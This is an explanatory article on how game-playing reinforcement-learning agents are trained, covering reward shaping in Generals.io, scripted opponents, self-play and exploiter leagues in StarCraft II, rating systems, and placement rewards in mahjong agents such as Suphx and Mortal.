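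In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained a first agent with human data and reward shaping. It began by imitating 16,320 games that featured strong players, then played against the three most recent earlier versions of itself. The shaping potential compared the two sides' land, soldiers and castles. After 36 hours on one graphics card, the agent was among the top 25 players on the public ladder.

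The researchers also trained an agent without reward shaping, starting from the same imitation-trained model. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against it. The unshaped agent spent most of its time gathering soldiers and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. The shaped agent built up its land and army and took fewer unnecessary risks.

Both versions played better than the agent trained only to imitate. The unshaped version won 68.8% of its games against that agent and the shaped version won 73.6%, a much smaller difference than when the two versions played each other. The overly aggressive style worked against a weak opponent but not a careful one.

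This kind of reward shaping should not change which policy is best, so more training might have removed the aggression. Straka and colleagues tested this idea on a larger scale in 2026, using a self-play agent that started from random settings and learned only from wins and losses.

Training made no progress with the generals at their normal distance of at least 17 steps, because an untrained player rarely finds the enemy general by chance. The researchers therefore started with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages: 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and finally 17 to 28, the range found in real games. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. This easy test was meant only to ensure that the agent could find and capture a general at the current distance.

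Training took seven days on four graphics cards. The agent went through about 40 billion turns, which would take more than 600 years at the browser's pace of two turns a second. To save time, the researchers discarded the three quarters of decisions with the smallest advantage estimates, whether positive or negative. Many of these came from games that were already decided, where no action changed the forecast much. This halved the time for each round of training. In shorter test runs of 24 hours, agents trained with such a filter finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents trained without one. (On this scale, a lead of 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of games.)

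For the matches against people, the researchers used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. In their development runs, the averaged network usually played better than the latest version. They suggest it retains ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer meets in self-play.

The agent finished first in ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games in two months, and 69.6% of those against people rated 100 or higher. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, by 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent, losing the other to a connection failure. The researchers recalculated the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period under six different settings, and the agent came first in each. Its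 lead over players with at least 100 games was statistically secure in five of the six.

The agent also learned to estimate where the enemy general was, although it received no reward for scouting. Attention in one part of the network tended to concentrate on the likely location. After first contact with the enemy but before the general came into view, this attention peaked on the correct block of nine cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the agent used that part of the network to choose its moves. Still, the result of the game was evidently enough to teach the agent something about hidden information, which StarCraft's engine score would never have rewarded.

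The researchers compared the two rewards in eight smaller runs, four with shaping and four without. Having more soldiers than the opponent added up to 0.3 to the potential, and having more land added up to another 0.3. For example, a player with 120 soldiers against the opponent's 100 got about 0.12 for soldiers. The final potential was zero, as the theorem requires.

| Training time on one graphics card | Average lead of the shaped agents | Their win rate against unshaped agents |
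|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 150 Elo points | 75% |
| 48 hours | 90 Elo points | 65% |

The shaped agents were slightly behind on average at the very beginning, then took a clear lead that later shrank. After 48 hours, the gap varied widely between runs. The two agents in each of the four pairs shared the same random starting point. In two pairs, the agents were practically level, and in the other two, the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points.

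Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training. Their final agent trained without shaping on more than ten times as many turns and became stronger than any human player on the ladder. But they did not train a shaped agent for as long, so one might have become stronger still or reached the same level sooner. Both groups of agents also started with the generals close together, so the comparison measures what shaping adds to an easier start, not whether shaping could replace it.

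### What stands in for intermediate rewards

An agent can learn from the outcome only if outcomes vary. If it wins with probability p and there are no draws, the variance of its reward is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an agent that wins half its games, 0.04 for one that wins 1%, and zero for one that always loses. Self-play between equal players keeps p at one half, but only in games that end with a winner. Two untrained Generals.io players at the normal distance would usually reach the time limit, and both would get 0.

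Starting the generals close together solved this problem in Generals.io because the agent can capture a nearby general in only a few moves, and most of what it learns still helps when the generals are farther apart. Dota 2 probably doesn't need an easier start, because its creeps march and attack without orders, so even games between unskilled players will often end with a winner. OpenAI's agents could then improve by playing more games.

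StarCraft II is harder on both counts. A player has to gather minerals, put up the right buildings and train soldiers before it can destroy anything important, and moving the two bases closer together would not shorten that sequence much. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without human data was still weaker than the "very easy" opponent after up to ten billion steps. The unshaped Generals.io agents in the 48-hour comparison had about half as many decisions to learn from, yet they had long since learned to find and capture a general. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that StarCraft would need a large increase in training.

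Human data filled that gap, but it has drawbacks that the other two approaches avoid. It requires a large archive of games by good players, which a new or unpopular game doesn't have. It also keeps the agent close to human strategies (in AlphaStar's case, through the penalty), which may prevent it from finding better ones. An easier starting position doesn't have this lasting effect if training ends with the normal game, but a designer has to find one that still teaches the right skills. Playing more games requires the least knowledge of the game, and it becomes practical when the game runs fast. Straka and colleagues wrote a new simulator for Generals.io that could run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics card, thousands of times as many as the 2025 version ran on ordinary processors.

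## Built-in opponents compared with opponents that learn

An outcome reward is based on winning but doesn't specify the opponent, which can be a simple script, an old copy of the agent, or a rival that looks for the agent's weaknesses. Training raises the agent's win rate only against the opponents it faces, so "maximise the chance of winning" is an incomplete goal until the designer specifies the opponent.

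### Best responses in rock-paper-scissors

Let u(π, σ) be the average result when an agent with policy π plays an opponent with policy σ, counting +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A best response to σ is a policy π that maximizes u(π, σ). The opponent can also be a mixture, for example one that picks among several strategies at random before each game.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can win every game against an opponent that always plays rock by always playing paper. The same policy loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. More training against the first opponent would not reveal this weakness, because the agent already gets the highest possible return.

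| Agent's policy | Against always rock | Against always scissors | Against the opponent that does best against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy is the equilibrium policy, and no opponent can beat it on average. But it wins only a third of its games against an opponent that always plays rock, so an agent that trains against that opponent would have to give up reward to learn the equilibrium policy.

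Strategies in StarCraft II beat one another in a similar cycle. To simplify, an early attack beats a player who spends everything on the economy, a strong economy beats a player who builds heavy defences, and heavy defences beat the early attack. An agent trained against a script that always favours its economy would learn to attack early, and could then lose to anyone who builds heavy defences.

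### Ten levels of script

The built-in opponent's easiest level is "very easy", and the strongest level that does not cheat is level 7, "elite". *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the strongest cheating level, CheatInsane, as seeing the whole map and gathering resources faster than a normal player.

Scripted opponents take little compute to run. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, from Nanjing University, describes running 50 games at once on a single machine with four graphics cards and finishing 100 full games in about four minutes. With a learning opponent, the machine would also have had to compute the moves of a second neural network. A script follows the same rules at a given level throughout training, so a rising win rate means that the agent has improved, and different research groups can compare their results. A new agent can also start at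 a level where it has some chance of winning.

Built-in opponents are predictable, which is their main weakness for training. The Nanjing group's simplest battle policy had only one action, sending the army to attack a fixed list of positions around the mineral fields, because the enemy always settles there. So the agent didn't need to scout or decide where to fight. The agent had only two types of soldier and tended to attack early, before the built-in opponent had built up its forces.

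Even the cheating levels can be vulnerable to crude attacks. An early version of DeepMind's agent won half of its games against the "Insane" script by sending its workers to attack as soon as the game began, according to an announcement quoted in a Hacker News discussion with neovive. Extra income is of little use if the attack arrives before the script can spend it.

### Working up through the levels

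An agent that loses nearly every game learns little, so the Nanjing group used *curriculum learning*, which means training on easy tasks first and then continuing on harder ones. The group trained agents at level 2, then moved the same networks to level 5 and finally to level 7. An agent trained from scratch at level 7 hardly improved.

The group tried three ways of controlling the army. The *combat rule* used the fixed list of positions. The *combat network* used images of the map and screen to choose where to attack or retreat. The *mixture model* added an option to the combat network to attack the fixed positions in turn. After training up to level 7, each agent played 100 games at every level, including the three cheating levels it had never trained on.

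| Level | Combat rule | Combat network | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | 47% | 97% |
| 5 | 95% | 39% | 100% |
| 6 | 88% | 73% | 90% |
| 7 | 78% | 66% | 93% |
| 8 (cheats) | 70% | 56% | 74% |
| 9 (cheats) | 73% | 52% | 71% |
| 10 (cheats) | 60% | 41% | 43% |

The combat network won more often at level 7 than at levels 3, 4 and 5, although the script is stronger at level 7. Many of the games it didn't win at the lower levels were draws, because the network sometimes failed to find a hidden building before the 15-minute limit. The group doesn't give the number of draws, but writes that the network's record would still be good if draws counted as wins.

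The mixture model's results support this explanation. The model could send the army around the likely building sites, and it won all 100 games at level 5, where the combat network won 39. The draws don't explain the whole pattern, though, because the combat network also had to find the last building at levels 1 and 2, where it won almost every game.

The group calls the mixture model the best of the three at levels 1 to 9, but the combat rule won two more games than it did at both level 4 and level 9. Differences that small could easily be chance in 100 games. Against the strongest script, level 10, the combat rule won 60 games and the mixture model won 43, although the combat rule's battle plan involves no decisions and the mixture model's can react to the enemy.

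### An adjustable handicap

The ten levels are so far apart that an agent may win almost every game at one level and few at the next. An agent for Warcraft III, another Blizzard strategy game, avoided this with a continuous difficulty adjustment. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, reports that a developer with the Reddit username ToraxXx trained the agent on a single desktop computer and announced it on October 18, 2026.

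During training, the system kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games. This keeps the results informative, since they vary most when wins and losses are equally likely. The finished agent won 90% of its games against the game's "insane" level, which sees the whole map and collects double the normal income.

The developer gave the agent no handwritten strategy. The agent received numbers, such as the positions and health of units, instead of images, which saved a great deal of computation. According to Voss, faster simulation of the game also made the project feasible, and ToraxXx may have used coding agents to speed up the simulation.

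Voss calls the method self-play, but an agent in self-play faces versions of itself, and the income adjustment applied to Blizzard's script. The developer may have combined the two methods. Which opponents the agent trained against affects what the 90% means. Extra income lets a script build more units without changing the rules it follows, so an agent that trains only against the script learns to beat stronger versions of one style of play. It may never face an opponent that hides its army or changes its plan after seeing the agent's.

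### What a win over the elite script proves

In 2017, no learning agent could beat the easiest built-in StarCraft II opponent, so beating the level 7 opponent a year later was progress. Soon afterwards, agents trained only to copy human players beat that level almost every time.

Vinyals and colleagues rated the scripts on the same Elo scale as their own agents. The elite script was only 185 points above the "very easy" one. Their agent trained by imitation alone was 333 points above the elite script, and the best agent in these tests was 1,221 points above it.

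AlphaStar's imitation agent beat the elite script in 87% of games when both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. Further training on games won by strong players raised this to 96%. On Battle.net, the Protoss version of this further-trained agent had a rating of 3,607, while the final Protoss AlphaStar reached 6,275. Taken at face value, Blizzard's rating model predicts that the weaker of two players that far apart would win about one game in a million. Against the elite script, the final agent could have improved on the imitation agent by at most four percentage points, because the imitation agent already won 96% of its games.

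Wang and colleagues found similar results with StarCraft Commander (SCC), an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai that reached professional level with far less computation than AlphaStar. Its imitation version won 97% of its games against the elite script when both sides played Terran on the map Triton, and 87% to 95% on other maps or against other races. An early version trained to copy only 4,638 recorded games won slightly more than 70% at its peak.

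CheatInsane was harder for the imitation agent, which won between 8% and 38% of its games at that level. But this level also stopped being a useful test once SCC had trained by reinforcement learning. The final agent won at least 96% of its games against CheatInsane on all three test maps and against all three races, although it had trained only as Terran against Terran on Triton.

Only games against people still showed large differences. On a rating scale that sets the imitation agent at 0, a version of SCC rated about 905 beat a player in Master, the second-highest league, by four games to one. A version rated 1,070 beat a Grandmaster by only three to two, and one rated 1,240 beat another Grandmaster by five to none. In June 2020 the final agents, each rated above 1,500, won best-of-three matches against two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, each by two games to none.

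### Self-play and its cycles

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so nobody has to script it or decide when to make it stronger. The drawback is that the environment changes as the opponent learns.

The Nanjing group had this problem on a small scale even with scripted enemies. Its agent had three networks, and each learned as if the other two were a fixed part of the environment, even though all three were changing at once. At high levels this sometimes made training unstable. The researchers got steadier progress by updating the networks in turn, but this required more games.

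Training against opponents that learn can also cycle. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock and then repeatedly switches to the best response to its latest version. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth is the same as the first, so the cycle can't be detected from the win rate against the latest version.

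*Fictitious self-play* breaks the cycle by training against all past versions equally. After one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, the best response to the mixture is paper, which earns 0.5 on average, while scissors earns 0. Paper remains the best response until it makes up more than two thirds of the history, after which scissors is better. The agent keeps switching moves, but less and less often, and each move's share of the whole history approaches one third. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. The latest version has no such guarantee, and in this example it always plays a single move.

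The drawback is that a strong agent learns almost nothing from playing beginners it always defeats, and beginners make up a growing share of its opponents as it improves.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

AlphaStar's researchers kept the past versions but changed how often each one appeared. In *prioritised fictitious self-play*, agent A meets a past player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

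where the sum runs over every candidate C. The function f turns a win rate into a weight. The usual choice was

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where p is a positive number that determines how strongly the sampling favours difficult opponents. An opponent that A always beats gets a weight of 0 and never appears. For opponents that are far too strong, this rule wastes games as well, so the researchers sometimes used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

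Take an invented league of four past players, with p = 2 for the first rule:

| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal sampling | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 69% | 28% |

The player that the agent beats 20% of the time has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64 under the first rule. The weights of all four players add up to 0 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.93, so this player appears in 0.64 / 0.93, or 69%, of the games.

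The difference is greater in a large league. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 players but loses every game to a 100th, which has found a flaw in its defence. With equal sampling, the agent meets that player in only 1% of its games, and the flaw lowers its average win rate by only about one percentage point. With the first rule and p = 2, it meets that player in 80% of its games. Switching from equal sampling to the weighted rule therefore shifts the aim of training from a good average towards a better worst result, although the reward for a win is +1 in both cases.

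### A league with specialists

Past versions of an agent may all share a blind spot. If none of them tried an early attack with a certain unit, the agent can't learn to stop that attack by playing against them, however they are sampled. AlphaStar's *league* therefore included agents trained to find weaknesses. Twelve agents trained at once, four for each race, and frozen copies of them were regularly added as new players. In 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

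The three *main agents* were the ones that later played against people. They spent 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league, weighted by difficulty. The other 15% were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and past specialists that had exposed their weaknesses. If there were no such opponents, these games were also self-play.

Three *main exploiters* played only against main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three current main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games spent part of its time playing older main agents, from which it could learn more.

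Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. They played against all past players, weighted by difficulty. When an exploiter beat every player in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit, the system added a copy of it to the league, then reset the exploiter with a probability of 25%. DeepMind described the process as fully automated.

Vinyals and colleagues write that the three kinds of agent differed only in which opponents they faced, when copies of them joined the league, and how likely they were to start over. Exploiters and main agents were both rewarded for winning, but the same reward leads to a different policy when an agent trains against a narrower set of opponents.

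A main exploiter might learn to build cannons beside the enemy base in the first minutes. If the main agent has never seen this attack, it loses most of its games to the exploiter, even though other players would easily defeat the exploiter. If the exploiter had to beat everyone, training would steer it away from cannons before the attack became dangerous. The attack is useful because it forces the main agent to learn a defence it will need against people, who also try such attacks. Once the main agent has learned that defence, resetting the exploiter makes it more likely to find another flaw.

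The exploiters were trained to win every game against the opponents the league gave them, and they had no reward for losing. Smithsonian Magazine described them as willing to take a beating and compared them to a practice squad that helps a quarterback work out plays, which explains their role but not how they were rewarded.

The finished league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. A cycle counted only if each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Recent main agents consistently beat older ones, and exploiters became less successful against the main agents as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were fixing their weaknesses.

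SCC's developers used the same three roles but found that exploiters took longer to train as the main agents improved. Some attacks, such as the "reaper rush", an early raid with fast Terran soldiers, were also too hard to discover from wins and losses alone. The developers' solution, *agent branching*, starts an exploiter from the current main agent and gives it an extra reward for following a chosen human strategy. The extra reward made the exploiter a better specialist, and the main agent learned to stop reaper rushes, even from human players.

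### How much the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league on one map with Protoss on both sides. They first compared four ways of choosing opponents in a league of only main agents. They measured the Elo rating and each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
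| Current versions only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half current, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | About 70% |

Plain self-play learned quickly and came within 21 points of the best method. But at a typical point in training, some earlier version beat the agent more than half the time, so the agent had forgotten how to handle something it once could. Training only against past versions prevented this but was slow. The mixture learned nearly as fast as self-play and also avoided this forgetting.

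Next the researchers added the specialists, rated the main agents, and measured *relative population performance*, which compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players. A league with a high value can exploit other leagues without being easy to exploit itself.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
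| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, far more than the choice between plain self-play and the mixture did. They had an even larger effect on the strength of the league as a whole.

The test may favour the full league somewhat, because the opponents used for the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from a full league, and a main agent that had trained against exploiters was better prepared for them. The larger leagues also used more computation because they trained more agents, and Vinyals and colleagues don't report how well a main agent would have done if the extra computation had gone to training it alone. Every agent started by imitating human play and was penalised for departing from it, so the results apply to self-play from that starting point.

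### Agents that did without a league

Wang and colleagues also found self-play insufficient for StarCraft, but they give no figures. In other games, agents became very strong without a league. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues trained only against its current policy, and Patwa's Big 2 agents also did best with this method.

The board game Stratego provides stronger evidence, because its players have more opportunity to exploit a predictable opponent. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the other cannot see, and has to bluff about which are strong. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Ataraxos, which was trained for a few thousand dollars. Earlier projects had spent millions without reaching the level of the best human players.

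Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. AlphaStar's anonymous games on Battle.net did not test whether an opponent could find and use a weakness over repeated games.

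Twenty games against one person can't rule out a weakness that a program built to look for one would find. Ataraxos also searched ahead during its games, so self-play alone doesn't explain its success. Still, it had not trained against a league of specialist opponents before it faced a champion who was looking for its mistakes.

OpenAI's Dota 2 duel bot also learned by self-play, but after it beat top professionals, other players soon found ways to beat it. OpenAI described one that relied on two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace. These made a hero fast enough to catch and kill the bot early, and the player then had to use that lead to kill it a second time. Several strong players also killed it early by landing three to five hits with a difficult spell. An agent doesn't learn to counter a strategy in self-play if neither copy tries it.

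*Pluto*, a newer project, applies self-play to StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. A single neural network plays all three races without scripted moves. Pluto also counts its wins and losses with each opening against each opponent, and uses these counts to choose its next opening. This moves its choice of opening towards a best response to the opponent it is facing. The project's page gives no win rates, so Pluto is not yet evidence that self-play is enough for StarCraft.

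Several differences could explain why StarCraft agents needed a league and others did not. StarCraft has many types of unit, some of which can't attack others at all, so a player without the right unit may lose to a plan that would otherwise be weak. Generals.io has only one type of soldier. The StarCraft agents also started from human play and trained for a limited time, and nobody has shown whether longer self-play would have stopped the forgetting. An agent can also avoid cycles without a separate mixture of past versions if its network learns to choose between strategies at random, as the equilibrium policy does in rock-paper-scissors.

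A designer can start with plain self-play and decide later whether to build a league. Self-play needs less computing power than a league. AlphaStar's used 32 specialised processors for each of its twelve agents. After self-play, the designer can freeze the agent and train a new one only to beat it, as a main exploiter does. If the new agent soon wins 90% of the games, the first has a serious weakness, however well it does against scripted opponents. Failure is less conclusive, because a better exploiter might still succeed.

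## Final ranking and margin of victory as rewards

AlphaStar learned from wins and losses, and ratings measured how good it had become. In a one-against-one game, a reward for finishing first is the same as a reward for winning. With three or more players, the designer also has to decide what second place is worth. Go has only two players, but the designer can still choose whether to reward a win by fifty points more than a win by half a point.

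### Position, rating and league table

"Ranking" can mean a player's finishing position in one game, a rating that estimates the player's skill from many games, or a place in a league table. A league table puts players in order, so a player can move down it just because others have improved. Battle.net, for instance, uses ratings to sort StarCraft II players into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster.

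Most ratings rest on a formula that converts the gap between two players into a chance of winning. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues took from Blizzard, a player rated r beats an opponent rated rᵢ with probability

P(win) = N((r − rᵢ) / 568)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2. The constant is 400√(2 + u² + uᵢ²), where u and uᵢ are the uncertainties of the two ratings, both set to Battle.net's minimum of 0.1.

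AlphaStar's final Protoss agent was rated 6,275, and the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a member of the AlphaStar team, had an average Battle.net rating of 6,336. The gap is −61 points. Since −61 / 568 is about −0.11 and N(−0.11) is about 0.46, the agent should win about 46% of its matches against him. The final Zerg agent, rated 5,835, should win about 19%.

To rate a new player, Vinyals and colleagues used the formula to find the rating that made the player's results most probable. Suppose an agent wins three of four games against opponents rated 6,000. The formula gives a player with a 383-point lead a 75% chance of winning, so the estimate is 6,383. If the agent had won all four, raising the estimate would always improve the fit, so the games would set no upper limit. The researchers tested the method on TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334, two points from Battle.net's figure.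 AlphaStar's final ratings came from 30 games per race. With that few games against evenly matched opponents, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 130 points.

The older Elo system uses a similar curve. In an example from Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a player rated 2,100 has an 85% chance of beating one rated 1,800. After the match, the system changes each player's rating by

K(S − E)

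where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the chance of winning that the formula gave beforehand, and K sets the step size. With K = 20, the favourite gains 3 points by winning and loses 17 by losing.

### Why ratings rarely serve as rewards

Using this change in rating as the reward would give the agent the same incentive as an outcome reward, because E is fixed before the match begins and the agent can influence only S. Against a given opponent, the policy that gains the most rating points is the one that wins most often.

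Using the rating itself as the reward would make learning harder. A rating changes slowly over many games, so it contains even less information about which actions were good than a single result does. It also depends on the other players, so an agent that could choose its opponents might gain more from finding overrated ones than from playing better. In self-play, where both sides are copies of the same agent, one copy gains exactly the rating points the other loses, so the ratings don't show whether the agent is improving.

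A single number also can't represent a cycle. If three StarCraft agents beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts even matches although every match is one-sided.

For these reasons, designers usually calculate ratings after training, or use them to choose opponents and decide which agents to keep.

### What second place is worth

A *placement reward* assigns a number to each finishing position. In a four-player game, a winner-takes-all reward might give 1 for first place and 0 for the rest. An evenly spaced reward of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is equivalent to rewarding a better average position. A top-heavy reward, such as 10, 3, 1 and 0, gives far more for first place but still gives something for second and third.

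Rewards can also put the most weight on avoiding last place. Tenhou, a popular Japanese website for the four-player tile game mahjong, deducts ranking points for finishing last, with larger deductions for stronger players. In one of its formats, a player ranked 7 dan gets 90 points for first place, 45 for second, 0 for third and −135 for last.

Suppose a player can secure second place or take a gamble that leads to first place 40% of the time and last place 60% of the time.

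| Reward for 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th | Certain second place | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Gamble |
| Top-heavy: 10, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | Gamble |
| Evenly spaced: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.2 | Second place |
| Tenhou, 7 dan: 90, 45, 0, −135 | 45 | −45 | Second place |

If u₁, u₂ and u₄ are the rewards for first, second and fourth, the gamble is right when its chance of reaching first place exceeds

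(u₂ − u₄) / (u₁ − u₄)

This threshold is 0% for winner-takes-all, 30% for the top-heavy reward, 67% for even spacing and 80% on Tenhou. An agent trained under one reward will therefore misplay such situations under another, however skilled it is.

A University of Tokyo project trained one mahjong model on the placement points used by professional leagues and another on those used by the online site Tenhou. According to IPA's *麻雀プロのための AI牌譜解析ツール* (an AI tool for analysing mahjong games, made for professionals), existing programs suited only the online rules. The model trained on professional points took first place more often, and the one trained on online points finished last less often. *深層強化学習を用いた麻雀AI に関する研究* (research on mahjong AI using deep reinforcement learning), by 大神, 天野 and 鶴岡, describes how they switched between the rules. A network predicts the probability of each finishing position,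 and the program multiplies these probabilities by the points of whichever rules apply.

The choice of points can also change which agent looks better in an evaluation. Xu (2026), in *Text Is the Bottleneck*, trained small language models to imitate mahjong players and entered each in 100 games against three copies of Mortal, an open-source mahjong program. One model finished first 14 times and last 45 times, while a smaller one finished first 10 times and last 39 times. The larger model had the better average position, 3.01 against 3.03, but the smaller one lost fewer Tenhou points, 36 per game against 41. Both gaps are well within what chance could produce in 100 games, so the results do not establish which model is stronger.

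A winner-takes-all reward is the closest equivalent of an outcome reward, and it is similarly hard to learn from because an agent that improves from usually finishing last to usually finishing second would get the same reward.

### More than two sides

In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can push an equilibrium policy's average result below the value of the game. With three players, this guarantee does not hold, even if the rewards always add up to zero.

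In an invented game, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody gains anything. If one differs from the other two, that player gives 1 point to each of them. Choosing at random is an equilibrium in which everyone averages 0. But if two of the players agree to make the same random choice every time, the third is the odd one out in half of the games and loses 1 point per game on average, whatever policy it uses.

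Always choosing heads is also an equilibrium, and so is always choosing tails. Three copies of an agent in self-play could settle on heads, while three copies in another training run settle on tails. Every agent gets 0 within its own group, but a heads player that joins two tails players loses 2 points in every game. Success in self-play is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will do against strangers than it is in a two-player game. The convergence guarantee for fictitious self-play also covers only two-player zero-sum games.

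These problems could arise in the free-for-all mode of Generals.io. According to Straka and colleagues, a player who captures another's general takes all of that player's land and half of their army, and the last player with a general wins. The public scoreboard shows who is ahead. If one player has 120 soldiers and three others have 80 each, two of the weaker players could defeat the leader together. But the attackers would lose soldiers, which would benefit the player who stayed out. Whether an agent should join the attack depends on what the others have learned to do.

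The reward for each placement also affects whom players attack. If only the winner is rewarded, the weaker players have little to lose by attacking the leader. If second and third place also bring a reward, a weaker player may do better by eliminating the weakest player instead.

A player who can no longer win may still decide who does, which board-game players call *kingmaking*. Suppose a player with a few soldiers left can attack either of two stronger neighbours, and will finish third either way. Its reward is the same whichever it attacks, so training gives it no reason to prefer either. But its choice may decide which neighbour wins, and the neighbours then receive a win or a loss that had little to do with their own play.

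Straka and colleagues built the free-for-all mode into their simulator but left training in it for future work. Researchers have more experience training agents against several opponents in mahjong.

### Round scores and final places in mahjong

A mahjong game on Tenhou usually lasts 8 to 12 rounds. Each player starts with 25,000 points, and in each round the players draw and discard tiles until someone completes a winning hand or the tiles run out. The winner of a round takes points from the others. If the winning tile was another player's discard, all the points come from that player. The players' final ranking, from first to fourth, depends on their point totals at the end of the game.

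*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent from Microsoft Research Asia that had to reconcile the score of each round with the final ranking. Round scores are a frequent reward, but they can favour the wrong decisions. A player with a big lead in the last round gains almost nothing by winning it and could lose first place by discarding a tile that completes an opponent's high-scoring hand. Such a player may even do well to let the third- or fourth-placed player win the round, giving up round score to keep the second-placed player from catching up.

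The reward for final placement avoids this mistake but, like any outcome reward, gives every round in a game the same credit, even if one was brilliant and the other seven were poor.

The researchers' solution was a *global reward predictor*, a network that estimates the final placement reward from what has happened so far. After each round it receives the round's score, the accumulated scores, who is dealer, and counters for repeated deals and bets. The researchers trained it on games by top human players on Tenhou, adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between its forecast and the reward the player eventually got. Writing Φ(xᵏ) for the forecast after round k, the agent's reward for that round is

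Φ(xᵏ) − Φ(xᵏ⁻¹)

These rewards add up to the last forecast minus the first. StarCraft's engine-score reward has the same form. In mahjong, however, the last forecast comes when the final totals are known, so it should be close to the actual placement reward. If it is, maximising the sum also maximises the final result.

Mortal uses the same difference as its learning target. *FAQ*, by Mortal's developer Equim, gives sample forecasts for four players at the start of a game's fifth scheduled round. The last column multiplies these forecasts by Tenhou's points for a 7-dan player.

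| Player | Score | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Expected placement points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 29,000 | 30% | 33% | 27% | 11% | +27 |
| South | 14,200 | 8% | 10% | 17% | 65% | −77 |
| West | 27,200 | 25% | 29% | 32% | 14% | +16 |
| North | 29,600 | 38% | 29% | 24% | 10% | +34 |

If West now won a large hand from South, West's expected points might rise from 16 to 50, a reward of +34. East's might fall from 27 to 18, a reward of −9, even though East's score had not changed. (The figures after the win are invented.) A reward based on round scores would have given East 0 and would not have reflected its worse chances.

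To test the predictor, Li and colleagues compared four agents. The first only imitated human players. The second started from the first and learned from round scores. The third replaced round scores with the predictor's rewards. The fourth also used *oracle guiding*, in which the agent sees all the hidden tiles at the start of training and gradually loses access to them. Each of the three reinforcement-learning agents trained on 1.5 million games, which took 44 graphics cards two days.

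Each of the four agents then played a million games against three copies of a weaker imitation agent. The researchers compared them by *stable rank*, Tenhou's measure of long-term strength. With n₁, n₂ and n₄ for the numbers of first, second and fourth places, it is

(5n₁ + 2n₂) / n₄ − 2

The result is the dan level at which a player would neither gain nor lose ranking points on average, if first place earns 75 points, second place earns 30, and last place loses 30 plus 15 per dan.

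Learning from round scores improved on imitation, the predictor improved on round scores, and oracle guiding brought a further gain. Li and colleagues show the four stable ranks in a chart but do not state the values. The second and third agents differed only in their rewards, so they give a cleaner comparison of round score with final placement than most StarCraft results do. The researchers sampled 800,000 of the games a thousand times to measure the effect of luck in the tiles, but they do not report repeating the training, so the chart does not show how much results vary between training runs.

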